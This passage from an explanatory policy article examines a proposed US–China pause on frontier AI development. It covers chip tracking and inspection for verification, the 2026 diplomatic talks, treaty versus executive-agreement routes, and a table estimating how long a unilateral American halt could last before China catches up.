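| Verification | Chip counts, audited data centers and transparent research | Chip tracking, inspectors at monitored sites, interviews and whistleblowers |
| End | Restart in 2040 | When development is safe, potentially after decades |
| US elections to survive | Five congressional elections, two of them with a presidential race | Ten and five, if it ran for 20 years from 2029 |

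*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps restarting the race in worse conditions, and that a secret project becomes more likely the longer the pause lasts. Scher and colleagues reply in effect that nobody can set a date for solving alignment. They accept that the agreement they propose would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they prefer it to even a 10 percent chance of extinction.

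Plan A seems more likely to survive American politics, since it has an end date and lets AI improve for years first. But it would leave a short breakout time, because it stops when AI is already as good as top experts. It also has to get to 2029 without an agreement, although the AI Futures Project's own estimates put the Automated Coder milestone as early as 2027. Its five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's 18.9 months, so it depends heavily on control of the chip supply. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief online summary, the two countries would track 98.5 percent of chips, which would leave 1.5 million untracked if the world had 100 million AI chips.

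### How soon could inspectors start?

Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centers are doing only permitted work and that nobody is hiding others. Some of this needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. The obstacle is getting governments to let them in. After the 1987 missile treaty took effect in June 1988, American and Soviet inspectors were at each other's bases within about a month.

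Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are doing, so inspectors also have to tell a prohibited training run from the ordinary work of serving customers, preferably without seeing company secrets. The brief summary of Plan A estimates that verification technology that works without trust would take one to two years to develop. If serious work began in January 2027, the tools would be ready between early 2028 and early 2029, in time for Plan A's agreement. That is only one estimate, and it could easily be too short, because nobody has yet tested the equipment against a government trying to defeat it. An agreement in 2027 would have to start with inspectors, satellites and spies and add better tools later.

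### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials discussed AI before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that on September 25 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised talks on risks and benefits and a direct channel for AI incidents, but neither promised to limit any training.

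Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

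The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes pledges of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place as a separate meeting. Meanwhile, Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The chip controls may lengthen the American lead, but they make an agreement harder to reach. Trump has said Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

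An incident channel is much less than a pause, but a country that suspects cheating needs someone to call. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

### A treaty or something weaker

A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, the same share needed there to override a veto. If every senator votes, Democrats would need 11 Republicans to join them. The president also has to want the treaty, because Congress can't negotiate one without him. The process can be slow even when he does. Barack Obama signed the New START nuclear treaty with Russia in April 2010, and the Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26.

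Presidents often sign executive agreements instead of treaties. These need no Senate vote, but the next president can abandon them just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Trump also pulled out of the Iran deal in 2018. China would therefore have good reason to doubt any promise that rested on one president's signature.

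An executive agreement also gives the president no new power over private companies, so he could promise China an AI pause that he had no legal means of delivering.

Congress could solve this by approving an agreement through ordinary legislation, as it did in 1972 for a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers. In the next Senate that would take four Republican votes instead of 11, and the same law could order companies to comply. A 1961 law bars the president from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or legislation, but it is unclear whether a frontier model counts as an armament.

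### How long the United States could stop alone

The table applies the catch-up formula to each estimate of the lead. The third column assumes that China keeps moving at its present speed after American companies stop. The fourth assumes that four-fifths of China's progress comes from learning from those companies, as in the example with the 30-point gap. The last column makes the same assumption but ends the halt once China has closed half the capability gap, since few presidents would let a rival catch up fully before restarting.

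| Estimate | Lead | Longest halt at China's present speed | Longest halt if China mostly learns from the US | Halt that keeps half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, low end | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 2½ months |
| Scher and colleagues | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, average | 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 4½ months |
| AI Futures Project, high end | 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 5 months |

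A partial slowdown could last longer than a halt. In Gan's model, a leader that keeps about 0.85 percent of its compute on capability research is never quite overtaken. By the end, however, it has almost no time left to respond to a surprise.

Anthropic's six-week delay would not let China overtake the United States under any of the estimates. A year-long halt would avoid this only if the American lead is at least six months and China depends heavily on American progress, and a six-month lead would be used up entirely. The Sanders–Casar pause would probably last between one and three years, which is longer than the American lead would hold in most of these cases, so its supporters would need China to join during the pause.

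Stopping first might help persuade China. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Less than two months later American, British and Soviet ministers signed a treaty banning such tests, though their governments had been negotiating on and off for five years. A two-month American pause on frontier training would leave more than half the gap in place on every estimate in the table, and Washington could offer to extend the pause if China stopped too.
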